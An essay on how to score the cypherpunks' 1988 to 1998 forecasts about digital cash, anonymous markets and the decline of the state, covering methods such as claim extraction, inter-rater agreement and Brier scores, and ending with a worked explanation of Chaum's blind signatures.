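# Scoring the cypherpunks' forecasts, and what the score says about AI scenarios

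## The cypherpunks and what they forecast

The cypherpunks were a loose group of programmers, engineers and political activists who promoted strong encryption as a means of social change. They gathered around a mailing list that started in 1992. Between 1988 and 1998, people in and around the group forecast that encryption would bring money that no bank or government could trace, markets whose buyers and sellers never learn each other's names, and ways to enforce agreements without courts or police. Timothy May, their most prolific writer, called the result "crypto anarchy", a society in which encryption puts much trade and speech beyond the reach of governments.

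### The group and its aims

In September 1992, about 20 activists met in a living room near Berkeley, California, according to Anderson's *Cypherpunk Ethics*. The main founders were May, a former Intel engineer; Eric Hughes, a mathematician; and John Gilmore, a programmer who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. Jude Milhon, a hacker and writer, came up with the name "cypherpunks", a play on "cipher" and "cyberpunk", science fiction about hackers. The group's mailing list had no moderator. By December 1994 it had about 600 subscribers and carried at least 50 messages a day, according to May's *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*. About 200 people wrote most of the posts.

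Several of the best-known cypherpunks also belonged to the Extropians, a Californian movement that expected technology to lift the natural limits on human life and intelligence, and that saw government mainly as an obstacle. Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* traces the connection through digital cash. Hal Finney, a game developer, wrote a seven-page explanation of digital cash for the movement's journal in early 1993, and the computer scientist Nick Szabo moved to Amsterdam to work for DigiCash, which was trying to sell it. May posted *Libertaria in Cyberspace* (1992) to the Extropians' list in the month of the Berkeley meeting and sent it to the cypherpunks a year later. Libertarians had tried to found free territories on Pacific islands and had talked of using supertankers, but May thought all such places hopeless because a navy could sink or blockade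 them, whereas a worldwide computer network has no center to attack.

The group's two main aims were personal privacy and the undermining of states, according to *The Cyphernomicon* (May, 1994). Not everybody held both. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) wrote almost entirely about privacy, which he defined as the power to choose what to reveal about oneself. Someone who buys a magazine with cash has that power because the clerk doesn't need a name. *Cypherpunk* (Ramiro and de Queiroz, 2022) describes a list whose members ranged from anarcho-capitalists, who want markets to replace the state, to socialists. May agreed that views varied, but he thought libertarians were plainly the largest camp and could recall only one member who had given a coherent account of the socialist side. He also warned readers that his chapter on crypto anarchy did not represent the beliefs of all or even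 most cypherpunks. That warning matters when scoring "the cypherpunks" as a group, because the boldest forecasts are very often May's own.

### The tools behind the forecasts

With older ciphers, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, so they had to meet or trust a courier. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, removed that need. Each person generates a matched pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can read it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that brought the method to ordinary computers.

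A digital signature uses a pair of keys the other way round. The writer combines a message with the secret key to produce a string of digits, and anyone with the public key can check that the string fits the message. If someone changes a single letter of the message, the string no longer fits. Nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge a signature, so a reader can be confident that the same person wrote two messages without knowing who that person is.

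Encryption hides the content of a message but not who sent it to whom. The cypherpunks hid that with anonymous remailers, computers that strip the sender's address from an email and pass it on. The operator of a single remailer can still see both the sender and the recipient, so users chained several together, following a design that the cryptographer David Chaum published in 1981. The sender wraps the message in layers of encryption, one for each remailer. Each remailer removes one layer, which reveals only the next address, so the last operator can see the destination but not the origin. To trace the message, someone would have to get all the operators to cooperate, or watch the traffic entering and leaving the chain. May counted about 20 such remailers in 1994 and expected hundreds within a few years. A popular Finnish service was simpler. It used no encryption, and its users relied on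 the operator being honest and hard for foreign courts to reach.

To receive messages anonymously, a person can have them encrypted and posted where hundreds of people download everything. An observer then cannot tell which of those people holds the key. The cypherpunks' own mailing list could serve this purpose.

Together, these tools allow a pseudonym to have a reputation. A public key can act as a name, and someone who signs every post with the same key builds up a record that no impostor can take over. May called this standing "reputation capital". One example on the list was Pr0duct Cypher, who wrote an experimental digital cash program, signed every post and sent it through remailers. According to May, nobody else on the list knew who it was. The forecasts relied heavily on reputation because a cheated trader cannot sue someone known only by a public key. The owner of a respected pseudonym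 at least has a reputation to lose, unlike the owner of a new one.

### The main texts

The forecasts are scattered over ten years of manifestos, essays and technical proposals. In order of date, the main ones are:

- 1988: May, in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, forecast that the next ten years would make anonymous, untraceable dealing economically feasible and "essentially unstoppable", and that it would completely alter taxation, regulation and the keeping of secrets.
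- March 1993: Hughes forecast that cryptography would spread over the whole globe whatever the law, and that anonymous transaction systems would spread with it.
- September 1994: in *The Cyphernomicon*, a very long set of questions and answers, May forecast markets in secrets, stolen goods and killings, easier tax evasion and weaker central governments.
- 1994: Szabo, in *Smart Contracts*, argued that software could carry out the terms of many agreements by itself and so greatly reduce the costs of fraud and enforcement.
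- December 1994: in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, May forecast that nation-states would lose power and have to change how they collect tax, but that digital money would be slow to arrive.
- 1995 to 1996: Jim Bell, in "Assassination Politics", forecast that anonymous payments for the deaths of officials would bring governments down.
- 1996: May, in "True Nyms and Crypto Anarchy", repeated his case for a new audience, the readers of Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names*, with lasting pseudonyms at the center of it.
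- November 1998: Dai, in *b-money*, set out a design for money and contracts among people who cannot trace one another, and hoped it would help to make crypto anarchy practical.

The writers varied in how seriously they meant these statements as predictions. May later explained that he had written the 1988 manifesto quickly, in ironic imitation of the *Communist Manifesto*. By December 1994 he was much more careful. He wrote that he was making "no bold predictions" of sweeping change anytime soon, and he ruled out a wholesale move to life in cyberspace for the next few decades. Hughes forecast that privacy would become widespread only if people deployed the systems together, so the passage is partly an appeal for help. Elon University nevertheless files it in a database of predictions.

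Szabo and Wei Dai mostly proposed designs, which implied a forecast that such things could be built and that people would want them. *Wei Dai's original b-money announcement alongside PipeNet 1.1* (1998) introduced b-money to the list on November 26, 1998, as a side note to a new version of PipeNet, Dai's protocol for untraceable communication. May's ten years had just run out, yet Dai, who was fascinated by crypto anarchy, wrote that until then it had not been clear even in theory how a crypto-anarchist community could operate, since it lacked both a medium of exchange and a way to enforce contracts.

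### Four groups of forecasts

The forecasts fall into four groups: digital cash, anonymous markets, decentralized enforcement, and effects on the state.

Digital cash is electronic money that passes from person to person as notes and coins do. It is untraceable when nobody can link a payment to the payer or the payee. In the 1980s, Chaum worked out how a bank could use a technique called blind signatures to issue roughly this kind of money. May wrote in 1994 that untraceable cash was coming, but he called digital money "probably the weakest link". The hobbyist versions were clumsy, and nobody would want the money until there was something to buy with it, a problem he expected to resolve itself within several years. Some Extropians had aims beyond privacy. According to Reason, Max More, who co-founded the movement, wanted private currencies to compete with government money and thought anonymous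 cash would make the state's monopoly much harder to enforce. Dai's proposal needed no bank, and the paper that introduced Bitcoin later cited it.

May's interest in the subject began with anonymous markets, where buyers and sellers meet online and know each other only by pseudonym. In late 1987 he was discussing cryptography with Phil Salin, an entrepreneur behind an online marketplace for information such as repair advice and computer code. May realized that with untraceable payment, the same kind of market could sell military secrets. He later forecast trade in company secrets (citing BlackNet, a 1993 experiment), human organs and contract killings. He also expected "data havens", collections of records beyond the law's reach, where lenders could look up bankruptcies too old to be disclosed under American credit rules. Most of his examples are information, which can travel over a network.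 When he listed the uses of crypto anarchy in *The Cyphernomicon*, he promised digital black markets "at least for items that can be moved through cyberspace", which is a much safer claim than one about goods that need physical delivery.

People who trade this way need to hold each other to their deals. Decentralized enforcement covers the substitutes for courts and police: reputation, escrow (in which a third party holds the payment until the seller delivers), software and private force. May called fraud by people nobody can identify "one of the most interesting problems". He answered that cheats lose repeat business and that a prudent trader never stakes too much on one transaction. Szabo's solution was software, and Dai's was deposits that a party forfeits for breaking a contract. May also expected more contract killings, because people who cannot go to court, such as drug dealers, already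 rely on the threat of death to enforce their bargains. Bell wanted to use the same threat against governments.

The last group of forecasts concerns the state's power to tax, regulate, wiretap and keep secrets. May argued that half measures against encryption would fail. Two people with private computers can encrypt a message before it reaches the telephone line, so a government would have to open nearly every computer and every connection to inspection, including those abroad. He also thought that no country could cut itself off from the network without unacceptable harm. He had also described how to hide about 80 megabytes of data in the background noise of one digital music tape, where a police search would not find it.

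His writing is much less clear about how far the state would then decline. His 1993 email signature listed "collapse of governments" among his subjects, but his essay of late 1994 went no further than reduced power and new ways of collecting tax. Others on the list preferred a milder forecast. In January 1996 an anonymous member suggested "weak cryptoanarchy" as the better prediction, in a message that May quoted and answered in *Re: weak cryptoanarchy* (1996). In this version, encryption would let online communities exist without interference by force if they chose to. That could happen without any government collapsing, so the score depends heavily on which version is used.

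The four groups also depend on one another. When May reposted *Libertaria in Cyberspace* in 1993, he added that remailers would not be enough to bring it about without digital money, truly anonymous transactions, escrow services and reputations. A market with traceable payments does not stay anonymous for long, and untraceable money barely reduces tax revenue if hardly anyone accepts it. The texts therefore form a scenario, a connected story of how the future might go in which the later forecasts depend on the earlier ones.

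### Why people compare them with AI scenarios

Many scenarios about advanced AI follow the same reasoning as the cypherpunks' forecasts. A small technical group notices a new capability before most people, works out what it would let someone do, and concludes that it will transform society whether or not governments approve. Some of the same people were also involved in both. The Extropians counted artificial intelligence among the technologies they looked forward to, and Dai and the economist Robin Hanson, whom May thanked for discussions in 1994, both went on to write about the risks of AI.

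Early forecasts about AI are now old enough to check. *How prescient was the early AI safety community* (2026) used AI models to read documents from before 2015 and judge how well their predictions had held up. Its main finding was that Eliezer Yudkowsky was both the most wrong and the most prescient of the writers. That verdict is hard to use until someone separates the claims that succeeded from those that failed. The cypherpunks' forecasts can be checked in the same way, against about three decades of outcomes.

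The cypherpunks were trying to make their forecasts come true, which complicates scoring them. "Cypherpunks write code", as Hughes put it. By 1994 May was proud of having foreseen remailers and anonymous communication, but in the same sentence he credited the cypherpunks with helping to make them happen. He also kept going despite consequences he found disturbing. In 1988 he described the market for contract killings, which he thought inevitable, to Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology. By May's account, Drexler was aghast and told him it was immoral even to go on working out the implications.

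## Turning old texts into forecasts that can be scored

Nobody on the mailing list was writing for a future examiner. Most of the cypherpunks' forecasts have no date and no probability, and some have no clear meaning. Anyone who wants to score them has to supply what is missing, and each addition can help or hurt the author. The safest procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the list of sources, and publish it, before looking at any outcomes.
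2. Extract every claim about the future from those sources, including the dull ones.
3. Rewrite each claim with a date and with a test that two strangers would apply in the same way.
4. Have two people score every claim separately.
5. Report where they disagreed as well as what they agreed on.

Anyone scoring these forecasts today already knows about Bitcoin, and any AI model that might help has been trained on text about it. A scorer can't undo this hindsight but can at least write down the sources and tests before giving any marks, so that others can see whether either changed later.

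### Choosing the texts

The famous texts are a poor place to start, since many people read them only because of what happened later. When libcom.org reposted May's manifesto in 2018, the introduction called it "clairvoyant" and gave Bitcoin's rise in price as the reason to reread it. List members whose forecasts did not come true probably have no readers today. A score based only on the famous texts will therefore be too high.

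Holden Karnofsky faced the same problem when he looked into how well people had forecast technologies somewhat like advanced AI. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he explains that he asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, partly because the three science fiction writers clearly weren't famous just for having been right. Cypherpunks could likewise be chosen by what they were doing in the 1990s. The list's archive for 1992 to 1998 holds more than 98,000 posts from at least a thousand contributors, with a gap between March and July 1995. Rather than grade them all, someone could score every forecast in a few hundred posts drawn at random, to see how ordinary members did compared with the well-known ones.

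The other option is to use a sample that somebody else gathered for another purpose. Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people. A team compiled it in 2003 with money from the university and Pew Research. That date is a great advantage because the paper that introduced Bitcoin did not appear until 2008, so the compilers can't have picked statements because Bitcoin had borne them out. According to the university, the team spent a month listing 200 internet personalities and then eight months searching books, periodicals and the web for their names. It kept any prediction from 1990 to 1995 that it found, whoever had made it.

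The database also includes people who disagreed with May. In 1994 Chaum, whose company was trying to sell digital cash, called the suggestion that it would help people avoid tax "malicious slander" and pointed out that the bank would keep records of transfers and deposits, according to an entry that Elon University took from The New York Times. Another Elon University entry covers a 1994 article in which the computer scientist Lance Hoffman and his co-authors tied the future of digital cash to government approval. Statements like these are a useful baseline, because May deserves much more credit for a correct forecast that most informed people in 1994 thought absurd than for one they shared.

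The database can't be the only source, though. The period it covers leaves out the 1988 manifesto, Dai's b-money and everything May wrote in 1996. The compilers say that Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte are slightly overrepresented because they wrote whole books of predictions. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* explains that the compilers also dropped statements without a clear date and filed each of the rest under only one topic. Someone looking for forecasts about digital cash therefore has to search "E-cash", "Microtransactions", "Tax Issues" and "Anonymity/Personal Identity", and will still miss some.

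The entries need checking against the originals. One that Elon University attributes to May comes from a conversation in *Out of Control*, a 1994 book by Kevin Kelly, then editor of *Wired*. The summary opens with a remark about ransom notes and blackmail that Kelly made, then combines replies from May that are some way apart in the book. Between those replies, Kelly predicted that the tax authorities would find a new way to watch payments each time people found a new way to hide them. May dismissed this with "Encryption always wins." The summary includes May's line but omits Kelly's forecast, which would be a good one to compare with May's when scoring. The entry is also dated January 1, 1992, while Elon University's entry for Hughes from the same chapter is dated January 1, 1994. A two-year error is large when scoring how early or late a forecast was.

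The database's compilers say they did not classify its statements as right or wrong, because it was too soon to judge most of them. WRAL TechWire's *What happens when one holds a mirror to how humanity communicates?* (2012) reported that the project's researchers had found few of the early-1990s predictions mistaken, but that finding is only an impression until someone publishes the grading behind it.

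### Many claims from few minds

May wrote half of the eight main texts and most of what people now think of as cypherpunk ideology. A scorer could easily pull a hundred forecasts out of his writing, but they wouldn't be a hundred separate tests of his judgment because they rest on the same few premises, mainly that governments can't stop encryption and would lose too much by cutting themselves off from the network. In *The Cyphernomicon*, May calls this the "inevitability" argument and lists Duncan Frissell, Sandy Sandfort and Perry Metzger as others who often made it, and Finney as a critic of parts of it. Dozens of forecasts by several people would therefore fail together if one premise were wrong, and would look like a long run of independent successes if all the premises held.

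Writers also borrowed from one another. In 1992 Chaum described two directions for electronic payment, one toward close scrutiny of people's lives and the other toward a balance of power between individuals and organizations. He thought the shape of society in the next century might depend on which one won. (Elon University's entry lists the passage under December 1994, when *Wired* quoted it.) Four years later May told the list about a fork in the road between a surveillance state and crypto anarchy, which is the same idea and shouldn't be counted as a separate insight.

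According to a standard formula from survey statistics, *n* forecasts with an average correlation of *r* with one another carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 40 forecasts are equivalent to 40 / 12.7, or roughly three, independent ones. The 0.3 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true correlation among May's forecasts, but it may well be higher. The practical answer is to group claims by author and by shared premise, and to report a result for each group before giving any overall percentage.

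### Extracting the claims and rewriting them

The manifesto has six short paragraphs and about 15 forecasts, depending on how one divides them. People remember the anonymous markets but tend to forget that May also listed the technologies that would make it all possible, including ISDN telephone lines, tamper-proof boxes and satellite transmitters. *The Cyphernomicon* contains many more of these neglected claims. May expected network traffic to grow a thousandfold "in the coming years", a safe forecast in 1994. He also thought that official elections were unlikely to use cryptographic voting within the next decade. This is one of the few forecasts in the document with a deadline, and he was basically right, but people rarely mention it because it predicted that something would *not* happen. A scorer who extracts every forecast will include these neglected ones along with the famous ones.

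Dividing a passage into separate forecasts is difficult. May wrote that the state would try to slow the technology down, and that it would cite national security, the technology's use by drug dealers and tax evaders, and fears of social breakdown. If each reason counts as a separate forecast, he gets several easy successes from one sentence. A workable rule is to split a sentence only where one part could be true and another false, and to give every original sentence the same total weight.

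AI models can do some of this work, but they run into the same difficulty. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave two OpenAI models a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already graded. Across runs, GPT-4o found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article, and o1 found between 12 and 17. Both models are about two years old, and current ones may well be more consistent. But Spicer traced some of the difference from Arb's list to the model merging statements that human readers had kept separate, and a better model won't settle whether merging or separating them is correct. Spicer also left open whether the method would work on texts that only imply their predictions, as much of the cypherpunks' writing does.

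The next step is to rewrite each passage as a forecast that can be scored, which often shows how little the passage commits its author to. Elon University's *More from Steven Levy* collects nine statements from 1993 to 1995 by Levy, a journalist who covered the cypherpunks. Only one has a deadline. In 1995 he expected the internet to become nearly as widespread as the telephone within 15 years. On electronic money, he wrote that it could bring the anonymity of cash to online payments, that it might let others see a person's finances in uncomfortable detail, and that the various systems would prove to be "boons or disasters". These were sensible remarks for a journalist in 1994, but someone who picks among them afterwards can make it look as if Levy foresaw whatever happened.

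Hughes, by contrast, bet that once the market had settled, anonymous money would cost users 1 to 3 percent more than ordinary money, and 10 percent at most. This forecast is well suited to scoring because anyone can compare the fees. The database's summary of his prediction leaves out the figures but keeps his remark that anonymous money "might" become the only kind, which no outcome could contradict.

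The scorer needs a fixed order of preference for dates. If the text gives a deadline, the scorer should use it. If it doesn't, the scorer can use a date that the same author gave for the same development in another text written around the same time. If there is no such date, the claim gets no timing score, and the scorer should record only whether it has come true so far. If the scorer invented a deadline, the timing score would measure the scorer's guess instead of the author's forecast, even if the results looked tidier.

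Tests should also follow a forecast's exact wording. May wrote that anonymous markets would "make possible" a trade in assassinations. That could be true even if nobody ever ran such a market, whereas "there will be a trade in assassinations" requires actual customers. The test should follow the weaker wording, and the claim should then earn less credit. A forecast that only loosely resembles what happened should earn none. For example, the programmer Dan Luu notes that some people credit the architect Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because Fuller once forecast a way of accounting for wealth in terms of energy.

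### Prediction or implication

May might have objected to having his writing scored as forecasts. In *The Cyphernomicon*, he writes that his thinking is "not so much _prediction_ as examination of trends" and of what they imply. He compares strong encryption to steel girders. An architect can learn something from girders about which buildings are possible, but girders don't determine which ones people will put up. May also answers "We don't know" when asked how anyone can know that crypto anarchy will work.

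This is a fair point about some of May's claims. The claim that encryption allows two strangers to trade without being identified is about what the tools can do, and a mathematician could check it without waiting to see what happens. If May had made only claims like that, scoring them against outcomes would be the wrong method.

May didn't keep to it. A few lines after the girders, he says the effects are speculative but "probably include" more hiding of assets, markets in illegal services, more espionage and data havens, which is a forecast. He also took credit for having foreseen remailers, so he has to accept his failures as well. He didn't sound tentative to reporters either. Levy wrote, in an article that Elon University excerpts, that May believed crypto anarchy was inevitable despite the forces against it. Other forecasters have used the same defense after the event. Paul Ehrlich,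 who wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, later denied ever having made predictions, according to Luu.

The fairest way to score an implication is as a conditional forecast, of the form "if A happens, B will follow". The forecast is wrong if A happens and B doesn't, and the scorer sets it aside if A never happens. May, for example, argues that only a police state could stop crypto anarchy, with random searches of homes, a ban on cryptography and perhaps limits on owning computers. Anything short of that, he writes, will let the ideas develop far enough "to trigger the transition to a mostly crypto anarchic situation". No Western democracy has adopted measures like those, so the condition has been met there. May adds that most people need not take part, so the test of the outcome has to be whether a minority's use of the tools has put a large share of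 economic life beyond the reach of governments, rather than how many people use them. The share has to be large for the situation to count as "mostly" crypto anarchic.

Under this rule, May's modesty about prediction doesn't hurt his score where he was only describing what the tools allow. It protects him much less in the many places where he described what people and governments would do.

### Four scores for one sentence

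A single mark of right or wrong loses too much. When Luu graded a group of well-known futurists, some had named a correct outcome and given the wrong reason for it. Luu generously counted these as successes but thought that a strict reader would not. Four separate scores make the choice unnecessary:

- **Outcome:** whether the thing forecast came to exist at all.
- **Timing:** how many years early or late it came, against the date stated or implied.
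- **Mechanism:** whether it came about and worked in the way described.
- **Consequence:** whether it had the effects on society that the author forecast.

Timing is measured in years. A simple scale is enough for the other three, and Arb's works well: 2 for clearly right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 for clearly wrong.

The manifesto has one sentence with a deadline, so it is the natural one to try. In the summer of 1988, May wrote that the next ten years would bring enough extra speed to make the ideas "economically feasible and essentially unstoppable", which sets the deadline at the summer of 1998. The manifesto's preceding paragraph describes these ideas. People exchange messages, do business and agree contracts over a network without learning each other's legal names, and nobody can trace them.

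The deadline doesn't affect the outcome score. People can send anonymous messages, pay each other under pseudonyms, and make contracts that software carries out. The forecast earns at least a 1, or a 2 if the scorer doesn't require payments to be fully untraceable.

The timing of each part has to be scored separately, because the parts arrived so far apart. Remailers were carrying anonymous messages by the early 1990s, several years ahead of the deadline. Payments and contracts were not ready in time. Dai remarked in November 1998 that until then neither had been worked out even in theory. This is strong evidence that May missed the date, because Dai admired the idea and had no reason to play down its progress. If the Bitcoin network, which started in January 2009, counts as the missing means of payment, that part came more than ten years late. Averaging the early and late parts would give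 a delay of a few years, which is wrong for both.

May's mechanism was faster computers and networks. Both did become much faster, and computers ran the encryption without trouble. They mostly ran it as ordinary software, as with PGP in 1991, without the special encryption chips on his list. But according to Dai, payments without a bank were held up by the lack of a workable design, which faster hardware would not have produced. A score of 1 seems right.

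May predicted the consequences in the same paragraph as the ideas, writing that these developments would "alter completely" the nature of regulation and the ability to tax. Taken literally, this forecast scores 0, because governments still regulate and tax in recognizable ways. A scorer who reads "completely" as manifesto rhetoric might look for large changes instead and give it a 1.

"Essentially unstoppable" is the hardest part of May's forecast to test. In 1998 the United States still restricted exports of strong encryption but had not banned its use at home. The technology's survival under those conditions doesn't show that a government determined to stop it would have failed. May's exception for police states also makes the claim conditional. The strong version is therefore scored as "untested", and the weaker claim that no half measure would stop the spread is scored as a success.

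### Two scorers and their disagreements

Another scorer could defend different marks for nearly every part of that sentence, so one scorer isn't enough. One published grading found 86 percent of a list of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil correct, while Luu scored the same list at 7 percent.

Ideally, one scorer is sympathetic to the cypherpunks and the other is not. They should work from the same written tests, without discussing the cases, and publish both sets of marks. In Spicer's trial, 10 of the model's predictions matched ones on Arb's list, and the model gave 7 of those the same mark as Arb. That is respectable, but the model had marked rather harshly, and Spicer had adjusted its instructions several times to bring its marks closer to Arb's, so the two sets of marks were not fully independent.

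Some agreement is also due to chance. Two people who assign the marks 0, 1 and 2 at random, using each equally often, will agree on a third of the claims on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Agreement of 70 percent becomes (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With only ten claims, even the corrected figure is very rough.

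Disagreements between scorers are often the most useful part of the result. If two scorers accept the same facts but mark a forecast differently, the test was ambiguous, and readers should know that before relying on the total score.

### The Brier score and May's fork

Where a forecaster gives a probability, a more exact measure is available. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

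(probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens, so that is the score to beat. The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because if they believe an event has a 70 percent chance, any other answer makes their expected score worse.

Spicer considers the Brier score inappropriate for old texts of this kind. That is usually correct, because they contain no probabilities and the scorer would have to make them up, but there is at least one exception. On September 26, 1996, the journalist Declan McCullagh asked the list what would happen if governments responded to a terrorist bombing by banning online anonymity and all encryption they had no key to. May (1996), in *The Road to Crypto Anarchy*, replied that the two sides were in a race to a fork in the road. One branch led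 to a surveillance state that restricted cryptography, spending and the spread of information, and the other to a libertarian or anarcho-capitalist society whose members dealt with one another through secure private channels. May argued that each bombing pushed the world toward the surveillance state, while each new remailer or website pushed it toward the libertarian society. Beyond a certain point, he predicted, there would be too many encrypted channels for a crackdown to work.

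He thought there was about an 80 percent chance that "we'll win", and maybe a 30 percent chance that they had already won by passing the point of no return.

The score depends on what "win" means. If it means that strong encryption remains freely available, May's side won, and the 80 percent forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, which is excellent. If it means crypto anarchy, his side has not won, and the same forecast scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would get.

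His post supports both readings. He urges people to deploy as much encryption as possible, and adds that winning "will have some rather interesting consequences for society". This treats the spread of encryption as the victory and the social changes as its result. But his explanation of what it would mean to have already won includes being "on the path to crypto anarchy". Elsewhere in the post he sets a lower standard, by which he has surely won. He says he would settle for a world in which enough people are online and secure, even if many others are not, and that the rest could come later.

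The 30 percent is harder to score, since nobody can rerun history from 1996 to find out whether a ban would still have worked. Each combination of answers gives a different result:

| What happened | 80% "we'll win" | 30% "already won" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption stayed free, and by 1996 a ban was already too late | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Encryption stayed free, but in 1996 a ban could still have worked | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
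| "Winning" means crypto anarchy, which has not come | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| A constant 50%, in every case | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first row, May scores slightly worse than a coin toss even though his side won everything, because he was too cautious about how far they had already got.

A scorer who can't decide between the readings can still calculate how much the choice matters. May's 80 percent has a better expected score than a constant 50 percent only if the scorer is more than 65 percent sure that "win" refers to the availability of encryption, which is a lot of confidence to place in one word of an email. Even with the meaning settled, a single forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. People who are right exactly as often as they expect will still see one in five of their 80 percent forecasts fail, and their score on those forecasts will average 0.16 over the long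 run.

The fork itself is also a problem, because May offered only two outcomes and expected events to pull the world strongly toward one or the other. If the surveillance state gets the remaining 20 percent, no probability is left for a third outcome, in which neither side wins. Rich countries seem to have reached that third outcome, since most people there now carry phones with strong encryption, and their governments still tax them and collect a great deal of information about them.

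The original form of the Brier score can handle this case. It adds up the squared gaps for all the possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. May's 80, 20 and 0 percent would score 0.64 + 0.04 + 1, or 1.68. Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a third would score 0.67. So the same post can rank among the cypherpunks' best forecasts or score close to the worst possible, depending entirely on how the scorer words the test.

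## Digital cash: right about the thing, wrong about the form

The score for digital cash depends just as much on how the test is worded. In the loosest sense, digital cash is any money that people can send from one computer to another, which nearly everyone in a rich country now has. *Untraceable Digital Cash, Information Markets, and BlackNet* (May 1997) uses the strictest sense, in which "true" digital cash hides both the payer and the recipient. Chaum's design, which was behind most of the early forecasts, hid only the payer. A fair scoring therefore has to treat money that works without a bank and money that nobody can trace as separate forecasts.

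### The forecasts and their dates

May pushed back his forecast for digital cash. In *The Cyphernomicon*, in September 1994, he recalled thinking in 1988 that it would take "several more years". He then gave the same estimate again and added, "so what do I know?" Elsewhere in the document, he expected internet trade to need digital cash after about 1999. He also wrote that after 30 years, a period that ended in September 2024, people would know which of the cypherpunks' predictions had come true.

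In August 1994, Hughes made a more detailed forecast, which May reproduced. He expected money to become digital first and anonymous later, because traceable systems would not provoke regulators. He also thought it very unlikely that an American bank would be the first to issue anonymous digital dollars, and suggested that it might happen in London.

Chaum gave no dates. He told Levy in the December 1994 *Wired* article *E-Money (That's What I Want)* that society could choose between private and traceable payment only once. He expected companies to license his technology in time. According to Elon University, he said in 1995 that the future lay in chip cards that people could use with their own PCs.

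People outside the group were often just as confident. Levy thought electronic money was inevitable but allowed "years, perhaps decades" for it to replace notes and coins. Kelly was more careful, writing in *Out of Control* that digital cash could fail in everyday life but was almost certain to flourish on computer networks. According to Elon University, Walt Curtis of the chipmaker National Semiconductor said in 1994 that full deployment would take a decade.

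The figures came from the business press. *The Future of Money*, a *Business Week* article (Holland and Cortese, 1995), quoted a consultant who thought that as much as 20 percent of household spending could take place online within ten years. The head of BankAmerica expected electronic money to take off "fairly dramatically" in a couple of years. That November, the former chairman of Citicorp wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that Americans were "about to begin" using a new kind of money on smart cards, plastic cards with a microchip (Wriston, *Money*, 1995). *E-Cash Poses Worldwide Banking Threat* (1996) reported a market research firm's forecast of almost 30 billion "e-cash" transactions in 2005, out of a world total of about 1 trillion.

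None of these figures forecasts digital cash alone. The 20 percent refers to online spending by any means of payment, and it was far too high. Online sales made up only 2 to 3 percent of American retail sales in 2005, according to the Census Bureau. The 30 billion included phone cards, cash machine transactions and automated road tolls, so the firm could have been right without anyone using digital cash. But the figures provide a baseline for judging May's forecast. Established bankers, with no interest in crypto anarchy, also expected people to carry electronic cash by about 2000, so May deserves little extra credit for expecting some form of it.

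### How a bank can sign a coin it has not seen

Anyone can copy a digital file perfectly, so the same digital dollar could pay for a thousand things. A bank can prevent this by giving each digital coin a serial number and crossing the number off when the coin comes back. But the bank would then know who withdrew every coin and where they spent it. In the early 1980s Chaum invented the blind signature, which kept the serial numbers but stopped the bank from tracing coins to the people who withdrew them. Levy compared it to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The bank signs the outside, and the carbon copies the signature onto a note inside that the bank can't see.

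The mathematics uses RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption. The bank publishes two numbers, *n* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *d* and then to the power *e* gives the original number back. All the arithmetic is "mod *n*", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The procedure below builds on an explanation by Finney that May included in *The Cyphernomicon*:

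1. The customer picks a random serial number *x* and puts it through a one-way function *f*, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
2. The customer picks a second random number *r* to disguise the result, and sends the bank *D* = *f*(*x*) × *r*^*e*.
3. The bank deducts a dollar from the customer's account, raises *D* to its secret power and returns *D*^*d*, which equals *f*(*x*)^*d* × *r*.
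4. The customer divides by *r* and is left with *f*(*x*)^*d*, the bank's signature on a number that the bank has never seen. The coin is *x* together with this signature.
5. A shop raises the signature to the power *e* and checks that the answer is *f*(*x*).

For example, suppose the bank uses *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and the customer's *f*(*x*) is 5. The customer picks *r* = 2, calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The bank calculates 7⁷, divides by 33, and returns the remainder, 28. The customer divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. The shop calculates 14³ = 2,744 and divides by 33. The remainder is 5, which matches *f*(*x*), so the coin is good.

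The bank has seen only 7 and 28. When the coin comes back as 5 and 14, the bank can tell that the signature is its own but not which customer withdrew the coin. For example, a customer with *f*(*x*) = 31 and *r* = 7 would also have sent 7 and received 28, but ended up with the signature 4, so the withdrawal fits either coin equally well. More computing power doesn't help, because the bank's records don't contain the information that would link a coin to its withdrawal.

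Two details prevent fraud. First, the bank uses a different exponent for each denomination because it can't see what it is signing. A signature made with the one-dollar exponent is worth a dollar, whatever the signed message says. Second, the one-way function stops people from inventing coins. Without it, anyone could choose a random signature, raise it to the power *e* and use the result as the serial number.

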